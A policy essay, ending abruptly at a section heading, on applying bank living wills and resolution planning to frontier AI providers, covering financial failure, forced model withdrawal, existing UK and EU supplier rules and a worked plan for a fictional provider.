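# Living wills for AI providers: planning the wind-down of critical AI services on the model of bank resolution

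## How bank living wills work, and what an AI service is made of

A bank's living will, formally called a resolution plan, is a plan that a large bank writes while it is healthy to show how it could fail without cutting off the services other people depend on. Resolution is the process by which an authority deals with a failing bank so that its essential services continue and losses fall on its owners and creditors. The practice grew out of the financial crisis of 2007–08, when governments bailed out large banks with public money. Smith (2026), who runs resolution at the Bank of England, writes in *Planning to fail* that governments felt they had no choice, because the ordinary insolvency of a large bank would have caused serious problems for people, businesses and services.

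Some researchers want to apply ideas from bank regulation to frontier AI providers, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models and sell access to them. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a class of Systemically Important AI Institutions, modeled on the rules for the largest banks. The scheme is offered as a voluntary pilot that would start with the systems laboratories use internally and leave products for outside customers to a later phase. No country appears to have a resolution regime for AI companies in force.

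Suppose a frontier AI provider runs out of money on a Friday afternoon. A hospital group uses its model to turn doctors' dictation into discharge letters, a bank uses it to sort fraud alerts, and a government benefits office uses it to read incoming claims. The model still works as well as before, but the company cannot pay the owner of the data centre, and its engineers do not know whether they will get their salaries. On Monday morning, staff at all three customers will expect the software to work. Even a customer that chose its AI system carefully can end up in this position. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) describes firms whose AI is accurate, fair and well documented, but which have "a single, unsubstitutable dependency on one external model provider" and no rehearsed way to carry on without it. The policy question is whether the provider should have had to file a plan for that weekend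 in advance.

### Why a failing bank cannot wait for a court

When an ordinary company fails, a bankruptcy court freezes the claims against it. Creditors wait while the business is valued, and then the company reorganises or is sold in parts. Most of a furniture maker's suppliers can survive a few months of waiting. But a bank's creditors include its depositors, and freezing their claims would stop people from drawing their wages or paying their rent.

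Banks also fail faster. A bank lends out most of its deposits for years at a time, so it cannot repay everyone at once, and the depositors who leave first get all their money. Leaving early therefore makes sense even for someone who thinks the bank is probably sound. The resulting run turns a doubt about solvency (whether the bank owns more than it owes) into a shortage of cash. *Bridge to nowhere*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, describes solvency and cash problems arriving together as creditors flee. The trouble also spreads, because other banks have lent to the failing one and depositors elsewhere begin to worry about their own banks. Smith concludes from the failure of Silicon Valley Bank's UK arm in March 2023 that money now leaves much faster than it used to and that the authorities may have only days to act.

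### From Friday to Monday

In the United States the default for a failing bank group is still ordinary bankruptcy. Congress added a back-up in Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, for firms whose bankruptcy would do serious harm to financial stability. The trigger, meaning the event or measurement that sets a wind-down in motion, is a decision that needs "three keys". Two federal bodies must recommend the step, and then the Treasury Secretary decides in consultation with the President. The FDIC's *Overview of Resolution Under Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act* (2024) sets out what would follow. (The FDIC, or Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, insures bank deposits and deals with failed banks.)

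The FDIC would take over only the parent company at the top of the group, a method it calls single point of entry. The subsidiaries, which do nearly all the banking, stay open. The FDIC moves them into a new bridge company and leaves most of the parent's debts with the old company. It replaces the most senior leaders and keeps the staff it needs. If the group is short of cash, a government fund can lend to the bridge company. Banks must also arrange their financial contracts in advance so that trading partners do not cancel them all at once during the move. Payments continue, and depositors might notice little change.

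Britain has three ways to handle a failing bank, and the choice depends largely on the bank's size. Smith explains that a bank with more than £40 billion of assets should expect a "bail-in", in which the Bank of England turns the bank's debt into shares. For a smaller bank, the Bank of England looks for a buyer and runs a bridge bank itself if it finds none. Below about £25 billion, it may decide that insolvency is good enough, with depositors paid first. Between £25 billion and £40 billion, it decides case by case. Mortgage Professional America's *Bank of England updates bank failure playbook* quotes Paul Atkins, who chairs the US Securities and Exchange Commission, as saying that the British bail-in "can occur over a single weekend".

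A numerical example shows how a bail-in works. A bank has £100 billion of assets and owes £80 billion to depositors and £12 billion to bondholders, which leaves £8 billion for shareholders. It then loses £10 billion on bad loans. The first £8 billion of the loss wipes out the shareholders, and the other £2 billion reduces the bonds to £10 billion. The authority converts £8 billion of those bonds into new shares. The bank now has £90 billion of assets, £80 billion of deposits, £2 billion of bonds and £8 billion of new capital. The former bondholders own it, and no depositor has lost anything. This works only if the bonds already exist, so regulators require the largest banks to keep a minimum amount of such debt outstanding. Smith describes those banks as effectively insuring themselves.

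The law sets the order in which losses fall. Under American rules, as the FDIC (2012) summarises them, shareholders receive nothing until every other valid claim has been met, unsecured creditors bear losses, and the managers responsible lose their jobs. The creditors or the industry must repay whatever the government fund lent. Britain also lets creditors claim the difference if they do worse in a resolution than they would have done in insolvency. The FDIC expects the whole process to take nine months or longer, and whatever emerges should be smaller and easier to wind up.

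### What goes into the plan

This can be done in a weekend only if someone has already worked out how the bank fits together, which is the purpose of the living will. A bank starts by identifying its critical functions, the services whose sudden loss would harm the wider economy or public safety and which others could not quickly replace. The American rule, reproduced in Lexaris' *Resolution Plans*, calls these "critical operations" and ties them to the financial stability of the United States. Banks list them separately from their core business lines, whose failure would cost the bank material revenue, profit or franchise value. The two lists can differ because a payment-processing unit, for example, can be critical and earn very little.

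After the first plans arrived in July 2012, the US agencies found significant gaps in them. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, lists the five obstacles that the agencies then told banks to address:

- several insolvency proceedings competing with one another
- cooperation between countries
- operations and interconnections
- the reactions of trading partners
- cash and funding

The eCFR's *Informational content of a full resolution plan* sets out the current requirements, which cover many of the same topics in more detail.

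Most of the work of preparing a living will goes into tracing what each critical function depends on. The bank maps each function to the legal entity that performs it, and then to the staff, buildings, computer systems and service agreements that the entity shares with the rest of the group. For every key system, it records who owns or licenses the software. If a payments unit's software licence belongs to a sister company, and the people who maintain the software work for a third company, buying the unit alone would not give the buyer the software or staff needed to run it.

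The bank next describes how it would value its separable business lines, whether and how quickly it could sell them, and how each sale would affect the remaining businesses. It also sets out how much cash and capital each part needs, in normal times and in failure, and how it would keep the critical parts funded. It must estimate how long each step would take and disclose the weaknesses it knows about. The bank may not assume a government rescue, and it must allow for failure during a severe recession. Its board of directors approves the plan.

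Communication is more prominent in Britain, where large banks must show that they have enough money, can continue their business, and can communicate and coordinate during resolution. The major banks must also publish summaries of their preparations, according to the Bank of England.

US banks above a certain size file a second kind of plan, which covers the insured bank rather than the whole group. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses FDIC Update on Resolution Planning for Large Banks* (2026) explains that the banks inside the eight largest groups file these every other year, alternating with the group-level plans. In June 2026 the FDIC proposed to drop more than half of the required contents and to raise the size threshold from $50 billion of assets to $100 billion, which would exempt 16 of the 48 banks now covered. The FDIC's chairman, Travis Hill, complained of "lengthy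 narrative plans", as ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC seeks to ease large bank resolution planning requirements* (2026) reports. ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC updates IDI resolution planning for large banks* (2026) describes another project that shows what the agency wants instead, a test of how quickly a bank can fill an online data room for prospective bidders. Plans for AI companies could follow the same approach, since files that a buyer can use at short notice are more useful than a long narrative.

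### Who marks it, and what a fail costs

The Federal Reserve and the FDIC review the group-level plans together. The largest and most complex groups file every two years and the others every three, according to the Federal Reserve's *Resolution Plans*, and each plan has a public part and a confidential part. During the review, a bank must give the agencies the information and staff access they need to judge whether it could carry out the plan.

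The agencies class a weakness in a plan as either a "shortcoming", which the bank has to work on for its next plan, or a "deficiency", which is severe enough to bring extra requirements if the bank does not correct it (Federal Reserve, 2018). The bank has 90 days to repair a plan that the agencies find not credible, according to Banking Exchange's *Raising the bar on living wills*. If the new version also falls short, the eCFR's *Failure to cure deficiencies on resubmission of a resolution plan* allows the two agencies to jointly impose tougher capital, leverage or liquidity requirements, or restrict the bank's growth and activities. After two more years without an adequate plan, the regulation also allows them to order the bank to sell assets or operations if they judge the sale necessary for an orderly bankruptcy.

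The agencies have used the first of these sanctions. In 2016 they sent five firms joint notices of deficiencies, with a deadline of 1 October, according to the legal news site JD Supra. They still found problems in Wells Fargo's second attempt with "legal entity rationalization" (untangling which company in the group does what) and "shared services". They restricted the growth of its international and non-bank businesses and gave it until the end of March to fix the problems, the ABA Banking Journal (2016) reported. The FDIC and the Federal Reserve found no deficiencies or shortcomings in the 2025 plans of the eight largest US banks. When the FDIC described its resolution procedure in 2024, no bank of that class had yet gone through it.

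### The parts of an AI service

A bank serves its customers mostly by keeping accurate records and acting on them. If the records are right, the bank's new owner can honour them the next working day, and a customer's £500 is still £500. An AI service has to be produced anew each time somebody uses it, and it has more parts than users see in the chat window.

The core of an AI service is the model weights, a file of numbers learned in training. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. Most frontier providers keep their best weights secret, since a rival with a copy could sell the same service without paying for the training. Some companies publish their weights, so customers can download the model and run it themselves or pay someone else to run it.

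An AI service must run its model's weights to answer each request. This is called inference, and it uses computing power every time. Providers often rent the chips from cloud companies, so they must keep paying for as long as the service runs. This is probably the largest practical difference from a bank. An authority that set up a bridge company for an AI provider would need money for chips from the first hour. It would also need the cloud company to continue the lease, much as a bank's rescuers need trading partners to leave their contracts in place. Finally, it would need the provider's serving software, which spreads a very large model across many chips and is rarely easy to set up elsewhere.

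Some safety measures are built into the model's weights, because the provider has trained the model to refuse certain requests, and these transfer with the weights. Others depend on separate programs that screen inputs and outputs, and on staff who watch for abuse and close accounts. A buyer who took the weights without the filters would be running a more dangerous product under the same name. The service may also depend on a few engineers who know how the whole system behaves under load and who can find other jobs quickly.

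An AI service also includes things that belong, in some sense, to its customers. Accounts hold logins, permissions, usage limits and prepaid credit. If the provider goes bankrupt, customers with prepaid credit probably become creditors. Many organisations also pay for a fine-tuned version, which the provider makes by training the model further on examples the customer supplies. The result is often a small set of extra weights that works only with the original ones, so a copy would be useless to a customer who had lost the base model. Stored data includes uploaded documents, past conversations and search indexes. These indexes represent each document as a list of numbers produced by one particular model. Another provider's model cannot use those numbers, so a customer who switches has to rebuild the index.

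Agents are the newest part and the most awkward to stop. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, sometimes for hours, using tools such as email, databases or a web browser. If the service stops halfway through a task, the benefits office in the Friday case may be left with claims marked as approved but not yet paid. The agent may also hold passwords to the customer's systems, which somebody has to cancel.

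| Part | Who usually controls it | What a customer can take elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The provider | Nothing, unless the provider has published them |
| Computing power | The provider or its cloud landlord | Nothing; the customer can rent other chips but has no model to put on them |
| Safety filters | The provider | Only the customer's own rules about content |
| Staff | The provider | Nothing |
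| Accounts | The provider | Its own list of users and permissions |
| Fine-tuned versions | The provider | The training examples, seldom the finished version |
| Stored data | The provider | Documents and logs, if it exports them while the service still runs; indexes need rebuilding |
| Running agents | The provider, the customer or both | Instructions and tool connections; unfinished work only if somebody has saved it |

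The right-hand column describes common practice for closed models, and individual contracts differ. Most of what the customer can take is material it supplied itself. Even that needs adapting, because instructions that suit one model can produce worse answers from another. A dependent user (a person or organisation whose work would stop or degrade if a particular AI service stopped) therefore needs to have tested its fallback before the Friday. The fallback is the older model, rival's model, ordinary software or people it would switch to.

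### Out of money, or out of bounds

The example so far has covered financial failure, in which the provider cannot pay its bills but its models are safe to run. The other case is forced withdrawal, in which a model must stop because someone with the power to decide has judged it dangerous or unlawful, whatever the provider's finances.

Bank resolution is a much better model for a provider's financial failure than for the forced withdrawal of an AI system. After a financial failure, everyone wants the service to continue, and the difficulty is who pays for it and who runs it, so a bridge company makes sense. After a forced withdrawal, a bridge company would keep running the system that has to stop, and the critical function can continue only on a different system. A forced withdrawal can also come with much less warning, because accountants can see a cash shortage coming months ahead, while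 testers may discover a dangerous ability in a single afternoon.

Customers could easily miss that a fallback may work for one kind of failure but not another. Suppose the hospital group plans to switch to the same provider's previous model. That might work if the authorities withdraw the new model, provided the old one does not share the fault. It would not help if the provider went bankrupt, because both models would become unavailable. A rival's model covers both cases, although a danger found in one company's model may also exist in its competitors' models.

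Either kind of failure can also cause the other. A provider that has to withdraw its main product loses the revenue that pays for everything else. A provider short of cash may cut the staff who watch for abuse, which could make its model unsafe to run.

Forced withdrawal is itself a loose term, because a model can stop in several ways. Pausing means that the provider stops answering requests for a time and keeps the weights, the chips and the staff ready to resume. The June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5, a model made by the company Anthropic, is an example. Retiring a model is ordinary commercial housekeeping: the provider announces an end date, customers move to a successor, and the company can keep the old weights in storage. Shutting down means stopping every running copy at once, including those the company uses internally, with no promise of return. Deleting the weights, or locking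 them away where nobody can run them, would be a further step. (When a company announces that it has paused training, it usually means something else again, since the models already on sale carry on working.)

A pause and a shutdown look the same at first to a user who depends on the service, but they need different plans. A pause needs money to keep the idle service ready to restart, while a retirement mainly needs time. A shutdown needs a reliable way to find every copy of the model, and it reaches only the copies the provider controls. If someone has stolen the weights, or the provider has published them, other people can keep running the model after the provider switches off its own machines.

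## The case for requiring AI providers to file wind-down plans

The case for requiring AI providers to file wind-down plans is that if a hospital depends on a company for its discharge letters, and that company could close over a weekend, somebody should work out in advance how the letters will get written. Few people have set out this case in detail, and the closest thing to a formal proposal is one row of a table in Mehta's paper.

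Mehta starts from Basel III, the international bank standards that regulators agreed after the 2007–08 crisis, and from the separate reforms that accompanied it, including living wills. He takes six mechanisms and looks for an AI equivalent for each, without copying the banks' thresholds.

| Bank mechanism | Its job in banking | Mehta's AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-weighted capital buffers | Riskier lending needs more capital behind it | Riskier deployments need more safety testing and independent audit |
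| Extra rules for the largest banks | The most dangerous failures get the most attention | A class of Systemically Important AI Institutions |
| Counter-cyclical buffers | Banks build up capital during credit booms | Controls tighten when capabilities advance quickly and relax in calmer periods |
| Public disclosure | Outsiders can judge a bank's risks | Laboratories publish computing use, safety results and incident counts |
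| Living wills | A bank can fail in an orderly way | "AI retirement and emergency shutdown plans" |
| Technical staff at the central bank | Regulators can check a bank's own figures | A government unit that can check a laboratory's claims |

The plans in the fifth row would set out in advance how to interrupt or retire a dangerous model safely, and Mehta expects that writing them would expose hidden dependencies before a crisis. He finds a partial precedent in Anthropic's 2023 safety policy, which contained commitments to pause or halt. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite replaced these with Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports, and Mehta thinks the change makes a formal equivalent of the resolution plan more necessary. Even the old commitments would have been a poor substitute for such a plan, because they covered when the company would stop but not what the hospital should do next.

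Adapting the living will to AI also changes its purpose. A bank's plan deals with the bank's own insolvency, while Mehta's deals with a dangerous model at a company that may be solvent. His plan therefore covers forced withdrawal but not financial failure. His pilot also leaves out, at first, the outside customers whom either event would strand. A plan for the Friday case would have to cover both financial failure and these customers.

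Mehta is more specific about which companies should face the strictest rules, and presumably these companies would have to file wind-down plans. A laboratory would be classed as systemically important if its capabilities, its concentration of computing power or its integration into other organisations' systems would make its failure serious for the whole AI ecosystem. The label would apply to the company regardless of what happened to any single model, and major computing providers could also receive it.

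He also proposes scoring each model's risk by multiplying the computing power used to train it by two factors between 0 and 1, one for how freely the model can act and one for how many other systems and users it can affect. In his worked example, a hypothetical research agent took 3 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train and scores 0.70 for autonomy and 0.15 for reach, which gives 3.15 × 10²⁵. But the laboratory has disclosed only part of what the agent can do, so the regulator uses the upper ends of the plausible ranges, 0.85 and 0.25. The score roughly doubles to 6.4 × 10²⁵, above his illustrative threshold of 5 × 10²⁵ for the strictest tier.

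This score measures the harm a model could do while it runs, but a wind-down plan has to deal with the harm that follows when it stops. A modest system that only sorts emergency calls would score low, yet losing it would badly disrupt the ambulance service. Still, the score's reach factor overlaps with dependence, and the rule that secrecy counts against the company would carry over well. A regulator could presume that a provider has critical users until the provider shows otherwise.

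### Who else has proposed it

Only one author appears to have proposed living wills for AI companies, or an authority with the power to resolve such companies. Related work falls into two groups that rarely overlap, one for each of the two kinds of failure.

In safety research on dangerous models, the closest proposal to Mehta's is the "disaster resilience plan" in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of systems that companies use internally. Governments, AI companies, outside experts and AI safety institutes would write the plan together, starting from the company's own evidence that the system is safe, and it would list the actions they could take after an incident. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), which deals with pulling back models already in use, adds a reason not to leave this to the companies. A firm that shuts down a model loses money and reputation and may fall behind a less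 careful rival, so it may need outside support or incentives to act.

Ramzanali (2026), in *After the AI Crash*, urges the US Congress to prepare reforms now, because lawmakers who wait for a crisis pass whatever is ready. He cites J.P. Morgan analysts who expect $5 trillion of spending on AI infrastructure in five years and think the industry would need $650 billion of revenue a year to justify it. He puts 2025 revenue at $13 billion for OpenAI and $4 billion for Anthropic, but Reuters (August 2026), in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, put Anthropic's annualised revenue at more than fifteen times its 2025 total. The case for wind-down plans doesn't depend on the crash forecast being right, just as the case for a bank's living will doesn't depend on a forecast that the bank will fail.

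Ramzanali also worries that a problem at one AI developer, cloud company or chipmaker can spread quickly to the rest because they own parts of one another. This worry has held up better than his other one. He wants Congress to refuse bailouts, to buy stranded data centres cheaply for a public cloud, and to separate the ownership of models from the ownership of data centres. His eight reforms do not include a resolution authority or wind-down plans, though a public cloud could at least supply the chips to keep a failed provider's service going.

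### What planning would change

The strongest argument for compulsory plans is that nobody currently has a full picture of who depends on an AI provider. Each customer knows only about its own use, and the provider knows only who pays it. If a hospital buys dictation software from a small company that sends the recordings to a frontier model, the model provider's customer list includes the small company but not the hospital.

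Jonathan Shelby's *The AI Resilience Gap* describes how this happens inside a single financial firm. Staff often introduce AI below the level at which the firm catalogues its services, either inside a purchased product or through a delivery team that never updates the register. One outside model may then support the customer-service assistant, several internal tools and the checking of new customers' documents. These uses may not be critical individually, but they would all fail together. Banks found similar dependencies when they wrote living wills. According to *To be resolved*, another Risk.net article, the eight largest US groups listed 169 entities essential to their operations, about 21 each, and a large share were non-bank units and service providers.

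A regulator who holds several providers' plans can also notice when they conflict. Suppose three companies serve 40, 30 and 30 per cent of a market, and each already uses 85 per cent of its chips. The largest fails, and its plan relies on customers moving to the other two. Those two have spare capacity for only about 10.6 per cent of the market between them, so about a quarter of the displaced work would fit. Somebody must decide which customers get that capacity, preferably before hospitals are competing with less critical users for it. No single provider could work out the shortfall, since it doesn't know its rivals' spare capacity.

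Wind-down plans could also make a government's promise not to bail out AI companies believable. When a company is failing, the government will compare the cost of a rescue with the harm of closure. Suppose, with invented figures, that a sudden shutdown would cost the public $8 billion and a rescue would cost $5 billion. The government would be tempted to pay despite its promise. Lenders would know this, so they would lend cheaply, and the company would take bigger risks with the money. If a workable plan allowed an orderly closure that cost the public only $2 billion, refusing a rescue would cost less than paying for one, and lenders would have reason to believe the promise.

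Some evidence suggests the problem is already forming. Leicht, in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, recounts how OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested a "federal backstop" in an interview before its chief executive, Sam Altman, reined the idea in. Frazier, a law professor, warned in West Hawaii Today's *We may face another ‘too big to fail’ scenario as AI labs* (2024) that if an AI lab got into trouble, the public would probably have to rescue the risk-takers again. He proposed more testing, more competition and a rule that public services keep processes that work without AI. The last is in effect a wind-down plan for customers. It would help a benefits office, but the government would still lack a plan for the company.

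The argument holds only if the plan would work, because lenders who doubt it would work will still expect a rescue. Critics also argue that officially labeling a company too important to fail suddenly would itself make lenders expect a rescue.

### Why the duty should fall on the firm

Lawmakers who require wind-down plans must also decide who files them. Much AI legislation has attached duties to models above a certain size, but Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that this is the wrong target. Their example is SB 1047, a Californian bill, vetoed by the governor in September 2024, that would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Around the same time, OpenAI released o1, which gained much of its ability from extra computing while answering questions. It also released o1-mini, a smaller version that beat many frontier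 models at mathematics and coding but would almost certainly have fallen outside the bill.

They also doubt that regulators could apply such a threshold cleanly. Training runs fail and restart, and a company might or might not count the repeated work. A model may learn from data that another model used computing power to produce. Developers keep adjusting and combining their models, so it is often unclear when the result counts as a new model.

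Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead, mainly on the precedent of finance. Drug regulators can approve products because a batch of pills doesn't usually become riskier after it leaves the factory, but bank regulators supervise firms because trouble at a bank can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight. A widely used AI system is more like the financial product, since its safety depends on continuous monitoring by the company that runs it. As an illustration, they suggest covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on developing advanced general-purpose AI. Companies might split themselves up to stay below the threshold, but courts and bank regulators already know how to look through such arrangements, and the tactic would be obvious with five to ten frontier firms in the United States.

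They do not propose wind-down plans, and they leave open what a covered company should have to do. But their reasoning fits wind-down plans especially well, because only the company can go bankrupt, and the staff, chip leases and customer accounts belong to it too. They also describe an arrangement for another document that solves the problem of defining a new model. A developer must keep an up-to-date statement of intended behaviour covering every model it offers, and may draw the boundaries between models as it likes. A rule on wind-down plans could work the same way, so that a provider could never sell a model without some plan for withdrawing it.

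Research spending is a weaker guide here because it is a poor measure of how much others depend on a provider. A laboratory could spend $2 billion on research and have no customers, so its closure would hurt mainly its investors. But a company that spent very little on research could run a freely published model for half the hospitals in a country. The trigger for filing should probably combine size with critical use, which is closer to Mehta's criterion of integration into other systems.

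A requirement for AI providers to file wind-down plans could still be narrow. The US Government Accountability Office's *Financial Company Bankruptcies* reported that 79 financial companies had to file living wills at the time, but that fifteen of the largest global banks accounted for every deficiency regulators had found and nearly all the lesser shortcomings. Regulators may have looked harder at those fifteen, but the figures still suggest that a rule for a handful of AI providers would catch most of the important problems.

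The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial rules between countries, has extended resolution planning beyond banks to insurers and to clearing houses, the firms that stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets. The FSB lists 17 insurers that must meet its planning standards and reports on the readiness of 14 clearing houses and 29 banks, though it calls progress uneven across the three sectors. These are all financial firms whose regulators knew their business beforehand, whereas an AI regulator would have to build that knowledge. ARI, a US advocacy group, imagines a fictional developer where resident government examiners learn about a new model months before the company deploys it. ARI has testing in mind, but such examiners could also tell whether a wind-down plan described the company accurately.

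### The nearest rules in force

Financial regulators in Britain and the European Union already supervise some technology suppliers because banks depend on them. The rules for this supervision are the closest existing law comes to wind-down planning for AI, and supporters of compulsory plans would build on them.

Under a 2023 Act of Parliament, the British Treasury may designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure would threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England and two financial regulators published the detailed rules in November 2024. A designated supplier must be ready for the end of any service on which the system relies, whatever the reason. It needs arrangements to close the service in an orderly and timely way and, where applicable, to transfer it to someone else. It must also make sure that customers can recover their data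 and other assets in an accessible form. Because these duties fall on the supplier, they come close to requiring it to plan for its own exit.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, makes the customer responsible for most of the exit planning. Article 28 requires a bank or insurer to have an exit strategy for any technology service that supports a critical or important function. The customer must test its plan, identify alternatives and work out how to move its data. Under Article 30, the contract must provide for the return of data if the supplier becomes insolvent or closes, and must require the supplier to keep the service running during a transition period. EU supervisors can also designate critical suppliers and oversee them directly, with powers to demand information, inspect and make recommendations.

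These rules cover AI. Shelby points out that under DORA an AI system that supports a financial service counts as information and communication technology like any other, and that in Britain a firm must map any AI that an important service depends on. He argues that firms can't wait for the EU's AI Act, whose strictest duties take effect in late 2027 and 2028, because the resilience rules already apply to them.

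Direct supervision of AI companies has been slower. The EU's financial supervisors published their first list of critical suppliers in November 2025. Its 19 firms included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no company that mainly builds frontier models. Shelby wrote in July 2026 that commentators expected the British Treasury to designate major AI and cloud providers. Neither regime appears to cover a specialist frontier laboratory so far.

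Both regimes would leave gaps even if it had. They protect the financial system, so they would help the bank in the Friday case but not the hospital group or the benefits office. They also depend on the provider still being able to operate. A transition clause obliges the provider to keep serving its customers for some months, but a provider that can't pay for chips can't do that. The rules give no authority the power to take the company over, and they provide no fund to pay for the machines. Supporters of wind-down plans can fairly say that existing law requires customers to prepare for the provider's failure but requires very little of the provider's own finances.

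### A plan for an invented provider

A fictional provider, Wexcombe AI, makes it easier to judge what a wind-down plan would have to contain. Wexcombe sells access to its main model and still sells the previous one. It serves 20,000 organisations and pays two cloud companies $4 million a day for computing power. Its plan has to work in two different emergencies.

| Element | Wexcombe runs out of money | Wexcombe must withdraw its main model | Bank counterpart |
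|---|---|---|---|
| Critical uses | Keep these running and close the rest | Move these to a fallback first | List of critical operations |
| Triggers | Low cash or a missed payment for chips | A test result over a set danger line, or an official order | The authorities' decision to begin resolution |
| Fallback model | A rival's model | The older model, if it doesn't share the fault | A buyer or a bridge bank |
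| Data export | 90 days to collect everything | The same, from storage that stays on | Accurate records and a data room for bidders |
| Staff and computing power | Enough for critical uses, with money set aside | Enough to run the older model and help customers move | Shared-service agreements and cash estimates |
| Custody of weights | An outside custodian releases them to an approved successor | The custodian locks them away | None that is close |
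| Notices | Critical users and regulators first, then everyone | The same order, within an hour | Communication plans for resolution |

Listing the critical uses takes the most work, because Wexcombe doesn't know what most customers do with its model. It surveys its largest customers and requires software companies that resell its model to survey theirs. It finds 140 uses whose sudden loss would harm public safety or the economy, and sorts them into the three classes that Shelby proposes. In 35 cases, the customer could switch to another model quickly enough. In 90, the customer could keep a reduced service running with people or ordinary software. The remaining 15 have no workable fallback.

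The 90 need checking, since Shelby warns that a fallback is worthless without staff. A hospital may say that typists will take over the discharge letters, then let the typists go because the software works so well. Wexcombe's plan therefore counts a manual fallback only if the customer has used it for a full working day in the past six months.

The short list makes the plan affordable. The 140 critical uses take 6 per cent of Wexcombe's computing power, which costs $240,000 a day, and 60 engineers and support staff cost another $120,000 a day. Over 90 days, that comes to $32.4 million, about the cost of running the full service for eight days. The actual cost would be higher, because a large model needs a minimum number of machines however few people use it, but even if the computing cost twice as much, the total would be $54 million. Wexcombe sets the money aside in advance where its creditors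 can't reach it. It also pays the staff a bonus for staying and gets both cloud companies to agree not to cancel while the fund is paying them.

A wind-down plan that starts when the money has gone starts too late. But if Wexcombe must announce trouble when it has four months of cash left, customers will leave at once and the announcement will cause the failure, much as rumours cause a bank run. The plan therefore has two financial triggers. When Wexcombe's cash falls to 120 days of running costs, or $480 million, it tells the regulator in confidence. When its cash falls to 60 days, or $240 million, it tells critical users and begins moving them.

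The plan names the test results that would trigger the model's withdrawal. This follows Mehta, who would let a single dangerous test result tighten controls immediately, without waiting for slower measures. Wexcombe also needs a trigger for faults that an outage monitor would not detect. Shelby describes a credit-scoring model that answers every application on time while its judgments get steadily worse. A provider short of cash could cause a similar fault by quietly replacing its model with a cheaper one. The plan therefore sets test questions and an error rate at which the model counts as failed, even if it is still answering.

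Customers can switch to either fallback more easily if they have put a software layer between their own systems and the model, so Wexcombe publishes a standard design for such a layer. It would have little commercial reason to do this voluntarily, because the layer also makes it easier for customers to leave when nothing is wrong.

Data export is probably the part of a wind-down plan most likely to work. Customers can download their documents, logs and training examples in a common format at any time, and the storage stays on for 90 days after everything else has stopped. As with a bank's records, the files should be checked for accuracy during normal operations.

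Bank resolution offers the least guidance on model weights. Unlike most bank assets, weights can be copied, and a leaked copy can't be taken back. Wexcombe lodges an encrypted copy with an independent custodian, who can unlock it only with the regulator's agreement. The custodian releases the copy to a successor that meets a security standard after a financial failure, but keeps it locked after a forced withdrawal, even if creditors want to sell it.

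Notices go out in the order set by the plan, and their wording depends on the reason for the wind-down. If the cause is financial, Wexcombe can explain everything. If testers have found that the model can help someone build a weapon, the notice should tell the hospital what to switch to but leave out how the testers found this. Agents that are halfway through a job also need to be told to finish the current step, save their work, and give up any passwords. The list of critical uses goes in the confidential part of the plan, because attackers could use a list of 140 places where a failure would hurt the country.

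The 15 uses without a fallback remain. One belongs to a bank that replaced its old rules for spotting suspicious payments with an AI model and then scrapped the rules, which Shelby treats as the danger zone. Wexcombe can't fix that, but the bank and its regulator now know about it while Wexcombe is still healthy. The bank can rebuild the old rules or state openly that it accepts the risk.

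## The case for relying on competition, customers' own plans and bankruptcy law

Opponents of a special regime would call Wexcombe's plan unnecessary. They expect rivals to take over a failed provider's customers, bankruptcy courts to sort out its debts, and sensible customers to have a replacement ready. David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI czar, made the argument about competition in a post on X in November 2025. He wrote that the United States had at least five major frontier companies and that "If one fails, others will take its place."

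### The no-bailout debate

Sacks ruled out a bailout on the Thursday, in response to OpenAI. The day before, Sarah Friar had made her remark about a "federal backstop", which many people took as a request for the government to support AI companies as it had supported banks in 2008. She later said she had worded it clumsily.

Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, thinks the comparison with banks is wrong, because technology companies fail all the time and the industry is better for it. He describes them as groups of talented people with a common goal, who move to other companies when theirs fails. His example is OpenAI, which nearly collapsed in 2023 when its board dismissed Altman and almost all the staff said they would move to Microsoft. The move would probably have preserved the research, but a hospital using OpenAI's models could have lost its service, because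 the departing staff would have included the engineers who kept it running.

The economist Gary Smith compares big technology companies with the banks of 2008 by their leverage, the ratio of a firm's assets to its owners' share of them. Mind Matters' *If OpenAI fails, would the tech industry suffer?* reproduces the core of his argument. In 2008 commercial banks had leverage of more than 10 and investment banks had 30 to 40. At 40, a 2.5 per cent fall in the value of its assets could bankrupt a bank. Most big technology companies have little or no leverage. Suppose, with invented figures, that OpenAI fails owing $20 billion to a company with $500 billion of assets and $100 billion of debt. The owners' share falls from $400 billion to $380 billion. An investment bank of the same size with leverage of 40 would have failed too, because its owners' share would have been only $12.5 billion.

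Gary Smith also doubts that a rescue would pay for itself. The large banks of 2008 were basically profitable and repaid the government with interest within a few years, but in November 2025 he saw no clear path to profit for OpenAI.

His leverage argument is sound within its limits, though it would be weaker for a data-centre company that had borrowed heavily to build for one customer. It also covers only OpenAI's creditors. The hospital group in the Friday case has lent the provider nothing, but its discharge letters still stop.

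Leicht agrees that a bailout is unlikely. Governments rescue companies for jobs or strategic value, as the United States did with its carmakers in 2008–09 and the aircraft maker Lockheed in 1971. OpenAI employs few people, and other firms could reuse its chips and hire its staff. AI companies are also unpopular, so politicians would lose votes by rescuing one. But he doubts that the rest of the industry would survive OpenAI's failure unharmed, since so many companies have signed deals with it and so many investors treat it as a stand-in for AI as a whole. The journalist Shakeel Hashim, whom Albergotti cites as a dissenter, thinks politicians who believe that beating China at AI is a matter of survival would naturally support a backstop.

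Sacks could be right about the industry as a whole, since with five competing companies at least one will probably be selling a good model next year. But the hospital needs a model that works with its software within days, and whether it could switch that fast depends on how easily these services can be replaced.

### An AI provider in bankruptcy court

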